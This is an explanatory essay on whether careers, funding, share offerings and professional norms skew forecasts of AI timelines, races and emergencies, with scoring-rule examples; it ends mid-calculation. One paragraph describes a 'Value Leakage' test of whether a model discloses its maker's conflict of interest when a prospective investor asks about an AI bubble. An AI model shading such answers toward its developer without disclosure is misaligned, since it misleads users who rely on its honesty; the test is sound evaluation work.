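# Do institutional incentives bias forecasts of how fast AI crises and capability races unfold?

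## What is being forecast, who forecasts it, and what would count as bias

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach particular abilities and what will follow. Governments, companies and charities plan around these estimates, and many forecasters gain more from some answers than from others. If that gain systematically skews their forecasts, the forecasts have an incentive bias.

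Forecasts of AI are about as old as the field. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) traces them to a poll of those who attended the Dartmouth conference in the 1950s, and counts twelve major surveys since 2006. It judges most early attempts poor, but makes an exception for a 1995 forecast by the textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. They extrapolated chess programs' ratings since 1965 and correctly predicted that a machine would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess had an accepted measure of strength, but most other forecasts concerned machine intelligence in general, which has none. Without such a measure, a forecast depends more on the forecaster's judgement and whatever influences it.

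### Three kinds of speed

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, given as a date or as probabilities over dates. A contest forecast estimates whether and how soon a lead in AI will settle a rivalry between firms or states. An emergency forecast estimates how soon an accident, an attack or a loss of control will begin, how long it will run before anyone detects it, and how long it will then take to end.

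AI could advance quickly without any competitor winning the race quickly. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he expected models as intelligent as Nobel laureates across many fields within two to four years, with 70 or 80 percent confidence. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he also said that the cost of a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek had become the first Chinese company to match the engineering of the leading American companies. Amodei concluded that export controls on chips matter more than ever, since whoever spends most still gets the best model. But the same fall in cost lets competitors who are behind match last year's best models cheaply, so one could equally conclude that fast progress keeps leads short.

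Predicting when AI will be able to cause an emergency is also different from predicting the emergency itself, and even careful scorers can confuse the two. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly scoring of public forecasts, includes the policy researcher Miles Brundage's expectation that AI capable of causing a very serious incident, with billions in damage or hundreds dead, would arrive in 2025. Taylor marks it "likely false" because there was no strong sign that it came true. But Brundage was predicting what AI could cause, and a year without a disaster is weak evidence about that. A forecaster could also predict that a capability will arrive five years later than it does, yet predict that the resulting crisis will unfold in hours when it takes weeks.

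### The forecasters and their rewards

Leaders and staff of AI laboratories know things that outsiders do not, and public belief in fast progress helps them raise money, hire, sell and get governments to listen. Their interests can look mixed. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public, was warning that AI might soon improve itself and was urging an industry-wide pause. Nobody routinely scores laboratory forecasts, though outsiders such as Taylor do so when a statement is specific enough.

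Safety nonprofits need money from donors and attention from officials, and both groups respond to urgency. Some of these nonprofits check past forecasts. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, worked with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest to analyse how accurate the forecasts in a 2025 survey had been. Academics are rewarded with publications and the respect of their peers, which they can lose by confidently forecasting a near date. Many of their survey forecasts are for decades ahead, so few can be checked yet. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked a dozen experts to rate research questions for the field, and validating partly unresolved forecasts was among the highest priorities.

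Think tanks and defence bodies answer to sponsors and budget-holders who want early warning of threats. They often write scenarios without probabilities, which outsiders cannot score for accuracy.

Tournament forecasters, at the other extreme, put probabilities on questions with written resolution rules, and every forecast is scored. The prize money is usually small. For example, human entrants in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, shared $5,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Panels that mix the groups are useful for comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes one that surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and strong forecasters every month.

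Investors make or lose money on their forecasts, sometimes in large sums. One developer turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and his co-founder says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are the quickest to buy AI-made forecasts. But an investor's profit depends on their trades, not on whether their public statements are accurate. An investor who already holds shares in an AI company gains when other people become more optimistic about it, whatever the investor privately expects.

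AI systems now make forecasts too, and one won the Metaculus Cup that September. The company that trained a model has a stake in some of its answers. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a test of whether the model discloses this conflict of interest. A user tells the model that they may invest in the company that made it, hoping that the company will be first to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work). The user then asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. A lower estimate makes the investment look better. A second model checks the answer for that disclosure.

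### Four sources of error

At the same CFR event, Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He did not say whose code he meant or how to count it. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, charitably took him to mean code at Anthropic. It estimated, a little over seven months after the forecast, that AI wrote about 50 percent of merged lines (those accepted into the company's shared codebase), and near 90 percent on some teams. If the forecast was too fast, there are four ways that could have happened.

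Amodei may have made a plain error, seeing a steep curve and misjudging how quickly the habits of a few teams would spread to the rest. Plain errors are as likely to be early as late, so they should roughly cancel over many independent forecasts.

Selection bias is a skew in a set of forecasts caused by who enters a field or who chooses to publish, even if each person is sincere. Amodei told the CFR audience that he and his cofounders left OpenAI at the end of 2020 convinced that more computation and data would keep producing more capable models. Someone who doubted this had little reason to found such a company. On this reading, the founders held the belief before they had a stake in the company. Publication adds a second round of selection. Taylor acknowledges that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to be those who expect impressive results.

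A forecaster engaged in motivated reasoning is also sincere, but demands less evidence for welcome conclusions than for unwelcome ones. A chief executive who hears that one team has reached 90 percent may assume that team is typical, but would have asked questions if the figure had been 20 percent.

The harshest reading is strategic misrepresentation, which means deliberately distorting a forecast to win approval, money or influence. Redwood Research notes that Amodei had an incentive to imply both that progress was fast and that his prediction had come true, but offers no evidence that he privately believed something else in March 2025. The published number would have been the same in all four cases.

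Transport researchers have gone further than most in trying to tell such explanations apart. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) compared estimated with actual costs for 258 projects. Actual costs exceeded estimates in 86 percent of the projects and were 28 percent higher on average across the whole sample, and the errors had not shrunk in 70 years. They argued that honest technical mistakes would have scattered around zero, and that sincere optimism would have faded as the profession gained experience. Having ruled out both, they concluded that forecasters were lying to get projects built.

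This reasoning does not fully rule out honest error. If officials approve whichever projects look cheapest, the sample will keep honest estimates that happen to be too low and lose those that are too high, so the errors will be one-sided even if nobody lies. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say they lack final proof of lying, because people who have fabricated an estimate seldom admit it to researchers. They knew of one study that had obtained such admissions, in which planners and engineers told the transport scholar Martin Wachs that they had had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors.

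Later work in the same field offers a rule of thumb. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) holds that optimism explains more where political and organisational pressure is low, and deliberate distortion explains more where it is high. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) likewise expects misrepresentation to dominate in the largest projects. Frontier AI is a high-pressure setting, so by this rule deliberate distortion is the first explanation to suspect, but that does not prove that any particular forecaster is distorting.

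### Why an interest does not settle the matter

Amodei's forecast also shows the danger of looking only at motive, because whether it was right depends on the measure and the deadline, and knowing that he holds shares doesn't help with either. The technology blog Daring Fireball had marked the date a year ahead, expecting to laugh at the forecast. Its *Claim Chowder* (2026) instead concluded that 90 percent might well be right for all code written on that day in March 2026, and that Amodei's remarks had been more facile than false. In January, Fortune (2026) had reported that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, put the company's share of AI-written code at "pretty much 100%". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a more cautious figure of over 80 percent of merged code in May 2026. Taylor judges the forecast false and rejects lines of code as a relevant measure.

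A forecaster's interest changes how much a listener should learn from the forecast. Suppose a laboratory leader would announce "within three years" with 90 percent probability if that were true, and with 80 percent probability if it were false. A listener who began at 50 percent should move only to about 53 percent. If the speaker were disinterested and would make the false announcement only 30 percent of the time, the listener should move to 75 percent. The interested forecast is nearly uninformative, but a listener would be wrong to treat it as evidence that AI is far off.

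### How to score a forecast

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, about 30 percent of events given a 30 percent probability should happen. The Brier score, a broader measure, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better.

Take ten yes-or-no questions about AI milestones, of which three turn out "yes".

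| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% on all ten | Yes | 0.21 |
| B | 60% on all ten | No, far too high | 0.30 |
| C | 60% on five questions, including the three that happened; 0% on the rest | Yes | 0.12 |

A's forecasts were off by 0.7 on three questions and by 0.3 on seven. The squares of those gaps sum to 2.1, so A's Brier score is 0.21 per question. C is no better calibrated than A but gets a better Brier score because C's forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. B's error is the kind that matters for incentive bias because it runs in one direction.

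The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, one under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what they believe. Let someone believe that an event has a 30 percent chance and report a probability q. With chance 0.3 the penalty is (1 − q)², and with chance 0.7 it is q². The expected penalty is therefore

0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q² = (q − 0.3)² + 0.21.

The squared term is never negative and is zero only at q = 0.3, so an honest report has the lowest expected penalty, 0.21. Reporting either 50 percent or 10 percent raises it to 0.25. Not every plausible rule makes honesty the best strategy. If the penalty were the gap itself instead of its square, the expected penalty would be 0.3 + 0.4q, and the same forecaster would do best to report zero.

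The guarantee holds only if the forecaster cares solely about the score. Suppose the forecaster is also rewarded for sounding bold, through attention or investment, and this reward is worth b times the reported probability. The best report then becomes 0.3 + b/2. The forecaster reports 35 percent at b = 0.1 and 50 percent at b = 0.4. If caution is rewarded instead, b is negative and the report falls below 30 percent. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, find that the timing of a reward can also shift forecasts of events that can happen early.

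The simplest measure for date forecasts is signed error, the predicted date minus the actual date, so a positive value means the predicted date was too late. Redwood Research read Amodei's "three to six months" as a median of about 4.5 months and expected the milestone, reasonably defined, to take 9 to 15 months. If that expectation was right, the signed error is between −4.5 and −10.5 months. Signed errors can cancel when averaged. If one forecast is a year early and another is a year late, the average error is zero, which correctly reflects no overall lean toward early or late but hides the size of both misses.

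Unmet milestones also distort the record. Until a milestone is met, every forecast whose date has passed is known to be too early, and forecasts with later dates cannot yet be scored. Including only milestones that have been met biases the sample the other way, towards events that came surprisingly soon. Hoga and Lehmann avoid the problem by analysing only questions that had to be settled by a cut-off date, whether or not the event occurred.

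### What an incentive bias would look like

The b/2 in the formula above suggests that incentive bias would produce errors that share a direction and grow with the forecaster's stake. A shared direction is not enough to show bias, since selection or a surprise that affects all forecasters can also produce one. Errors that grow with the stake are stronger evidence. In the transport data, costs overran by an average of 45 percent for rail and 20 percent for roads. Flyvbjerg and colleagues speculate that rail promoters more often have to win a vote or a competition for funds, while road funding tends to be allocated by formula. Rail may also be harder to build, and their data do not separate the two explanations.

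A better design compares the same forecaster's answers under different rewards. If the forecaster slants answers to comparable questions when rewarded for doing so, neither selection into the field nor general optimism can explain the difference. For AI, the nearest equivalents are people who change employers or who answer the same question both in public and in a scored tournament. Separating motivated reasoning from strategic misrepresentation would also require evidence of what forecasters believed when they spoke, such as internal planning documents, private bets, or admissions like those Wachs obtained.

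## The case that careers, money and prestige favour short timelines

The mildest argument that forecasts lean towards short timelines relies only on selection bias. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, made this argument in two analyses.

### Who enters the field and who speaks up

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that AI experts will forecast earlier dates for human-level AI than randomly chosen people with the same knowledge would. A person's timeline depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on traits such as general optimism. People who expect fast progress are more likely to make a career of AI, and AI researchers who think human-level AI is near are more likely to work on it directly. Suppose ten equally well-informed people expect human-level AI in 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 years, and only those who expect it within 50 years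 join the field. The median forecast of all ten is 55 years, but the median inside the field is 30. The argument applies only where forecasts rest on personal judgement instead of a procedure that others can check, and AI Impacts thought most AI forecasts did.

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* adds that early dates are more likely to be published. People like to state views that they think others lack, which favours unusually late dates as well as unusually early ones, but the paper's other reasons all favour early dates. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write a worried book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers prefer worried books. People who collect predictions can add to the bias. Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test, a test of humanlike conversation,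 by 2029. One collection counted Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction and left out Kapor's "no". In another of AI Impacts' examples, ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will describe it, while the others have no reason to mention it, so even a careful collector would struggle to find their predictions.

AI Impacts estimated the size of the publication effect by comparing public statements with surveys. People can answer a survey without having anything striking to say. Answering takes little effort and is usually anonymous, and most people decide whether to take part before they see the question. The survey medians were later by less than a decade, which AI Impacts called a very rough estimate. This gap measures the publication effect only if statements and surveys differ for no other reason, which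 is doubtful. Someone who writes a book has usually thought about the question for longer than someone filling in a form, so part of the gap may reflect what the writer learned.

Comparing surveys with statements cannot show whether people who expect AI soon are more likely to enter the field, because most survey respondents work in it too. To look for this effect, AI Impacts compared groups within a set of predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety nonprofit. The median researcher working directly on artificial general intelligence (AGI) expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median among other AI researchers, who expected it earlier than people outside the field. AI Impacts treated these gaps as a rough upper limit on the bias and concluded that it probably ran to decades. But the samples were small. The predictions made since 2000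 included 13 by AGI researchers, 16 by other AI researchers, 6 by futurists and 6 by everyone else. AI Impacts also conceded that the people closest to the work might know more.

These estimates predate the recent acceleration in AI, so applying them to today's forecasts would be a mistake. Correcting a five-year forecast for two decades of optimism would turn it into a 25-year forecast, and a comparison of old predictions cannot support such a strong claim about present technology.

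### Taylor's charge and the replies

Jessica Taylor, who later scored the public forecasts for 2025, made a harsher case in a 2019 post, "The AI Timelines Scam". She argued that social and political pressures were distorting estimates of AI timelines, mostly by shortening them, and that people were falling for a lie. She thought it hardly mattered whether anyone was lying consciously, because the same pressures also affect people who believe what they say.

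Taylor argued mainly that the need for money encourages short timelines. Anyone who asks for a very large grant has to claim that the project is worth it, and an AI project looks more valuable if success is near. Her example was Henry Markram, who predicted in 2009 that his team would simulate a human brain by 2019. The European Union put 1.3 billion euros into the resulting Human Brain Project, but it had not produced the simulation by the end of 2019. Taylor added that fear of a rival's progress can also lead funders to spend more.

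Taylor also argued that the field filters criticism. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the AI methods of the day would not produce general intelligence, AI researchers shunned him. In 2018, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticised deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, some researchers told him to propose an alternative or to raise his objections within the field instead of in the press. Taylor reasoned that if critics may object to one route to AGI only by offering another, every permitted criticism comes with a new reason to expect AGI.

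Readers replied that the researchers who scolded Marcus were poor examples, because several of them thought AGI was far away. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, was saying so publicly. Zachary Lipton, a professor whom Taylor had quoted, wrote that he was considerably more sceptical about near-term AGI than Marcus was. Taylor answered that a field's norms can sustain a belief even when the people enforcing them reject it. That is possible, but in that case the episode is direct evidence of hostility to a critic and only indirect evidence of pressure towards early dates.

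Another reader said that most promoters of short timelines they knew worked in nonprofits, not in business. A third replied that nonprofits and universities also have a reason to exaggerate, because the guidance they sell is worth more when a technology seems both promising and dangerous. The second reader also suspected that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines. Taylor said she could not have written one.

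The most important reply is that pointing to motives does not answer an argument. Taylor partly accepted this, saying that the technical arguments matter for forecasting and that she would have written a substantially different post, or none, if she had thought the technical case for near-term AGI had merit. So her post tries to explain why people hold a belief that she had judged mistaken on other grounds. A speaker's stake in the answer is also a much weaker reason to discount a published trend, which anyone can check, than to discount a bare assertion. One commenter who had sympathised with Taylor wrote six years later that AI's boosters, whatever their incentives, had been right in 2019 that most people underrated the technology.

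### Safety advocates as free publicity

Short timelines also come from safety advocates, whom Marcus blames in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026) for amplifying company hype. The advocates wanted to slow AI down, but he argues that by announcing that AGI was imminent, they gave developers free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. He connects this to Amodei's dispute with the Pentagon. Amodei refused to let it use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and for drones without human control, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then signed a contract with OpenAI. Marcus also fears that the public will ignore warnings when AGI really is close, because it will have heard too many false ones.

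The causal part of this argument is weak. Marcus says only that hype was "perhaps in part" behind Hegseth's aggression, and he does not show that officials would have wanted the technology any less without the advocates. His argument matters more for how listeners should count sources. People tend to trust a company's forecast more when its critics repeat it, because critics have no obvious reason to flatter the company. But if the critics took their expectations from the company, a listener who treats them as independent sources counts the same evidence twice. That could happen even if every advocate is sincere and gains nothing.

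Marcus also has a stake, since he has argued for years that language models have basic flaws, and his reputation benefits when they disappoint. He says timelines of two to three years fail the "sniff test", citing a list of failures he compiled in the summer of 2025, including miscounted letters and illegal chess moves. That list needs checking against each new generation of models. He does not see a longer timeline as a reason to relax, and says even 10 to 20 years is not a lot.

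### Forgotten if wrong, celebrated if right

Many predicted dates for AGI have passed, and the people who named them have seldom suffered for it. But a bold forecast that comes true can make a reputation. The pseudonymous writer Gwern gained lasting credibility from "The Scaling Hypothesis", an essay arguing that AI would keep improving as models grew larger. Because definitions of AGI are vague, forecasters whose dates have passed can also dispute what counts as AGI. If being right helps a forecaster ten times as much as being wrong hurts, a bold forecast is worth making for anyone who gives it more than a one-in-eleven chance. The argument is weaker for prominent people, because outsiders record their dates. Both Taylor and Daring Fireball held Amodei to his forecast about code.

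Media attention also favours early dates. Two of the most widely read AI forecasts of recent years are "Situational Awareness", an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and "AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. Both put transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did) only a few years away. "AI 2027" had an animated website, help from a popular blogger, and a video made about it. Readers who know the field only through such works will think its typical timeline is shorter than it is.

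AI 2027 is a rare case in which outsiders can see how a headline date was chosen. According to a co-author, 2027 was lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. He moved to 2028 before they published, but changing a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. Another author's median was 2031, but the team had agreed that the scenario should represent Kokotajlo's view. The co-author recalled giving some weight to the argument that the public should hear how soon things could become extreme, but was unsure whether this had made a difference, and said that the date's power to attract attention had not been an explicit consideration. A footnote on the front page disclosed that the authors' medians were somewhat later, though fewer people see a footnote than a title. The team seems to have kept 2027 mostly because the draft was nearly finished and partly because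 they wanted to warn the public.

Researchers can also have a good reason to write about early dates without expecting them. Suppose transformative AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving early and an 80 percent chance of arriving late, and an hour of preparation does five times as much good in the early case because fewer people will have had time to work on the problem. The expected value of an hour spent on the early case is 0.2 × 5 = 1, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the late case, so a sensible planner would work on the early case while thinking it unlikely. If many people in a field reason this way, most of its publications will concern early arrival, and outsiders will overestimate how many of its members expect it.

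This defence covers the choice of what to prepare for, but it does not justify stating an earlier date than one believes. Early dates also probably don't get the amount of attention that good planning would give them. Forecasters can avoid confusing planning priorities with predictions by publishing their whole probability distribution. For example, one of Kokotajlo's distributions shows that even a leading advocate of short timelines thinks a long wait is quite possible. It implies a 28 percent chance of transformative AI during the current American presidential term, 35 percent during the next, and 37 percent after that.

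### Fundraising, share offerings and staff equity

A company that sells shares gains directly when investors believe in fast progress. Anthropic published its stock-market prospectus in October 2026. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, more than 80 percent of the previous quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, so buyers of the shares are paying mainly for models that do not exist yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the business plan centres on using AI to improve AI, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise.

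Anthropic's prospectus pushes different forecasts in different directions. Thezvi thought it considerably played down the danger of AI to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Even so, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* counts about 94 pages of risk factors, including a statement that revenue will not keep growing at comparable rates. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so a company has more reason to be careful there than in an interview. A company raising money would most like the public to expect capabilities soon and disasters late or never, so investor-driven bias should affect forecasts of capability more than forecasts of emergencies.

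Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that by the end of September 2026 the company had also committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Managers who privately expected slow progress would be reckless to sign such contracts, so the contracts are evidence against strategic misrepresentation. Motivated reasoning may still affect the managers' forecasts, because signing gives them even more reason to believe that the demand will come.

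The documents establish the company's interest and show what it tells investors, but they do not show that anyone at Anthropic moved a forecast date because of the offering.

Staff equity could bias forecasts in a less visible way. Yeni Şafak puts Anthropic's valuation at about $2 trillion in mid-August and roughly $1.5 trillion by the time of the filing. On those figures, an employee whose shares were worth $2 million in August had lost half a million dollars by the filing. But one engineer's public forecast will not move the company's valuation, so the engineer has little to gain by misstating the forecast. If equity distorts the forecast, it probably makes some conclusions more comfortable to believe and public doubt more awkward. That effect is plausible, and comparing an employee's forecasts before and after selling the shares would test it.

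Founders are different because investors do listen to them. Anthropic's founders also have some protection if their forecasts fail. According to International Business Times, they control one special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, so disappointed shareholders could not easily vote them out.

### Grants, hiring and the dispute over Epoch AI

A nonprofit that depends on a few donors has reason to keep its conclusions within the range those donors consider worth funding. EA Funds, a charitable grant-maker, is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and has launched a Transformative AI Fund, which will support forecasting among other work. A forecaster who expects transformative AI in 2080 could apply, but would find it harder to explain why the work is urgent.

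Defenders of the safety field reply that people seeking wealth would be unlikely to choose it, and that its researchers have skills other employers want. Jaime Sevilla, who leads Epoch AI, says he has turned down opportunities to join major AI laboratories. This is good evidence against greed as a reason for entering the field, but weaker evidence about what happens afterwards, since even a director who gave up a higher salary has to raise next year's budget. The evidence that funding pressure shortens timelines consists of who funds whom and what the funders say they want. It includes no known case of a grantee shortening a timeline to win a grant.

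A dispute about Epoch AI best shows how such pressure might work. In *Announcing Epoch*, the founders said they would forecast transformative AI in close collaboration with other organisations, including Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. One participant in the dispute put Open Philanthropy's later support at about $9 million. In April 2025 three Epoch researchers, including the co-founder Tamay Besiroglu, left to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy by building simulated workplaces and training data. This angered people who had regarded Epoch as part of the effort to make AI safe.

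One critic wrote that forecasting organisations should be more careful about whom they hire. The critic valued a diversity of views, but argued that it works only if people who worry less about AI do not use what they learn to speed AI up. The critic added that funders now had less reason to support the researchers' former employer. An Epoch employee answered that hiring this way was likely to create an intellectual bubble, and that forecasts from its own advocates alone would serve the safety community badly.

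The departing researchers did not have unusually short timelines. One of Mechanize's founders had said he thought AGI was 30 to 40 years away. A hiring filter that excluded people like him would have removed some of the longest timelines at Epoch and made the average forecast there earlier, without anyone changing their mind. His forecast also fits poorly with the financial argument, because he gave a date decades away even though he had started a company whose value depends on AI replacing workers.

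The critics and their opponents disagreed about whether an employer can screen for conduct without screening for belief. Some participants proposed hiring people with any timeline, provided they accepted norms against starting companies that accelerate AI. Others doubted this would work, because someone who thinks AI is safe and beneficial sees nothing wrong with such a company and would not accept the norm. The norm would change nothing unless it deterred such people. If it did, most of the remaining staff would agree with the critics, with exceptions such as people who expect AI late but still consider it very dangerous.

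In the discussion, Sevilla said that he had grown more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more. One participant, without claiming that Epoch owed anything, asked whether an organisation whose views change after it has raised money may owe its donors a refund or a transfer of its unspent money. If donors adopted such a rule, research organisations would lose money for changing their minds, but only when they moved away from their donors' beliefs. Another participant worried about an incentive in the opposite direction, because optimists about AI can easily find business opportunities that depend on their staying optimistic.

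Status pressure appeared on a small scale in the same argument. When Matthew Barnett, one of the founders of Mechanize, defended the company on a forum, readers voted his defence below zero. A note in *casebash's shortform* asked them to use the separate disagreement button instead, because the defence was unpersuasive but deserved a hearing. A negative score is a minor penalty, but people who depend on the same community for jobs and grants may take it seriously.

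This is evidence of proposals to hire and fund partly by belief, but nothing in the exchange indicates that Epoch adopted them or changed a forecast. Sevilla insisted that his staff held a range of views, and noted that "AI 2027" and "Situational Awareness" both rely heavily on Epoch's work although he disagrees with their perspectives.

### Forecasts and findings held back

The clearest allegation that a company penalised someone over a timeline concerns Aschenbrenner. He says that OpenAI fired him in 2024 and told him that a major reason was a memo he had written about the company's security. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, the incident immediately before the firing involved a document on safety preparations that he had shared with outside researchers. OpenAI reportedly told him that the document contained sensitive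 information because one line mentioned planning for AGI by 2027–2028. Futurism's *Puppet Masters* adds that the personnel department called this projection confidential. thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI #8* that the company's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI, already had a public mission with the same planning date.

These reports all rely on a single source, Aschenbrenner's own account. If his account is right, OpenAI was holding back a short-timeline forecast, not promoting one. A company may want investors to expect rapid progress and still object when an employee writes down a specific year without permission.

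A second set of allegations concerns OpenAI's economists. Four anonymous sources told WIRED that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy and that at least two members of the team had left partly for that reason, according to an extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* mentions data on the jobs AI might replace as an example of the disputed research. One of those who left, the economist Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team felt a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

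That research was about AI's effects on work, not when AGI will arrive. If OpenAI did hold back evidence that AI was displacing workers, the public would have thought the disruption slower or milder than the company's own economists did. In both disputes, the alleged pressure would have made the public record less alarming, the opposite of what we would expect if the incentive were simply to hype AI.

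## The case that professional norms favour caution and long timelines

Ajeya Cotra's *Science and speculation* (2026) begins the essay on bias towards long timelines that Taylor said she could not have written. Cotra has forecast AI for years and works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. She compares science to a court, which disregards rumours about where a defendant was even though a rumour is some evidence. Scientists likewise refuse to count some kinds of evidence that a perfectly rational person would weigh, so science reaches the truth later than such a person would, and later than some individuals actually have.

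Cotra's example is Svante Arrhenius, who in 1896 made the first estimate of how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet. She dates the scientific consensus to about eighty years later, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its first assessment 94 years after his estimate. But Arrhenius is an easy case to pick in hindsight, and a fair test of the rules would also count the speculations of his day that careful scientists were right to ignore. Cotra thinks the rules are worth having because they produce conclusions that people can accept whatever they believed beforehand. She calls the arguments about superintelligence speculative, as Arrhenius's were, but does not mean they are wrong.

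### Erring on the side of least drama

Institutional slowness creates a bias only if it affects some findings more than others. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that scientists are slower to accept alarming findings than reassuring ones, a tendency they call "erring on the side of least drama". On their account, scientists value restraint and distrust emotion, so they demand more evidence for dramatic conclusions than for dull ones. This resembles motivated reasoning in favour of undramatic conclusions.

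Brysse and colleagues were answering a charge much like Taylor's, that climate scientists exaggerate to win attention and funding. Climate projections are old enough to check. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. In 2007, Arctic summer sea ice retreated much faster than in any of the models the panel had assessed. The panel had also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release. But the panel's first report predicted more warming than occurred, and its later temperature projections were about right.

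Their interviews are better evidence of motive than the errors are. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that scientists' best guesses for many recent climate scenarios were worse than the figures in the IPCC's report. He thought the scientists were protecting their credibility. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC reports, said that each report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. If Shanklin is right, some scientists published milder forecasts than they believed, which would be strategic misrepresentation.

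A committee can also produce a mild forecast without any member hiding a belief. The scientists who wrote the IPCC's 2007 report knew that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than models had predicted. They had no reliable way to forecast how the flow of ice would change, so they assumed it would stay roughly constant and projected a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. Individual scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres. Several of the report's authors have defended the choice as the best judgement they could make at the time. Brysse and colleagues suspect that the pull towards the less dramatic answer is stronger in groups than in individuals. They also found this pull in a debate where no industry had a stake, over whether a meteorite killed the dinosaurs. Many earth scientists resisted the idea, partly because it seemed too sensational.

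The hypothesis rests on a small set of projections, and a model that omits a process will often miss in one direction whatever its author's temperament. Some climate scientists reject the premise. After a New York Times opinion piece claimed that the field had badly underestimated climate change, Alexis Berg of Harvard replied, in Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, that projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. (The least-drama paper's own funders included a Princeton programme backed by the oil company BP, which hardly stood to gain from the finding.)

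AI researchers also depend on their peers' good opinion, and few claims are more dramatic than that machines will soon match people. But a dramatic AI forecast can raise the value of the forecaster's company, an incentive that climate scientists generally don't have. Most published AI forecasts also come from individuals, companies and surveys rather than committees that must agree on each number. If the least-drama effect exists in AI, it should be strongest in official reports and academic papers, and weakest in interviews with company founders.

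### What a false alarm costs

In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a major ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. They had measured high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical, and their chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused the agency of crying wolf for ideological reasons, and a scientist at another federal agency implied that it was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues, who recount the episode, knew of no similar attack on scientists for not being dramatic enough. In 2011, an Arctic hole comparable to some of the Antarctic ones opened.

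Listeners have some reason to punish false alarms. Rode and Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate apocalypse and found that those made before 2000 put it an average of 22 years away, and later ones an average of 21. Fischbeck said that after many failed predictions he might be unwilling to take the next one seriously. So official climate assessments may have been too mild while many of the predictions that reached the public were far too alarming.

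An unequal penalty can shift a forecast without changing the belief behind it. Suppose a professor thinks human-level AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2027 and 2047, and has to name one date. Each year by which the date proves too early costs three units of reputation, and each year by which it proves too late costs one. The expected cost is lowest at the date q for which

P(AI arrives by q) = 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75.

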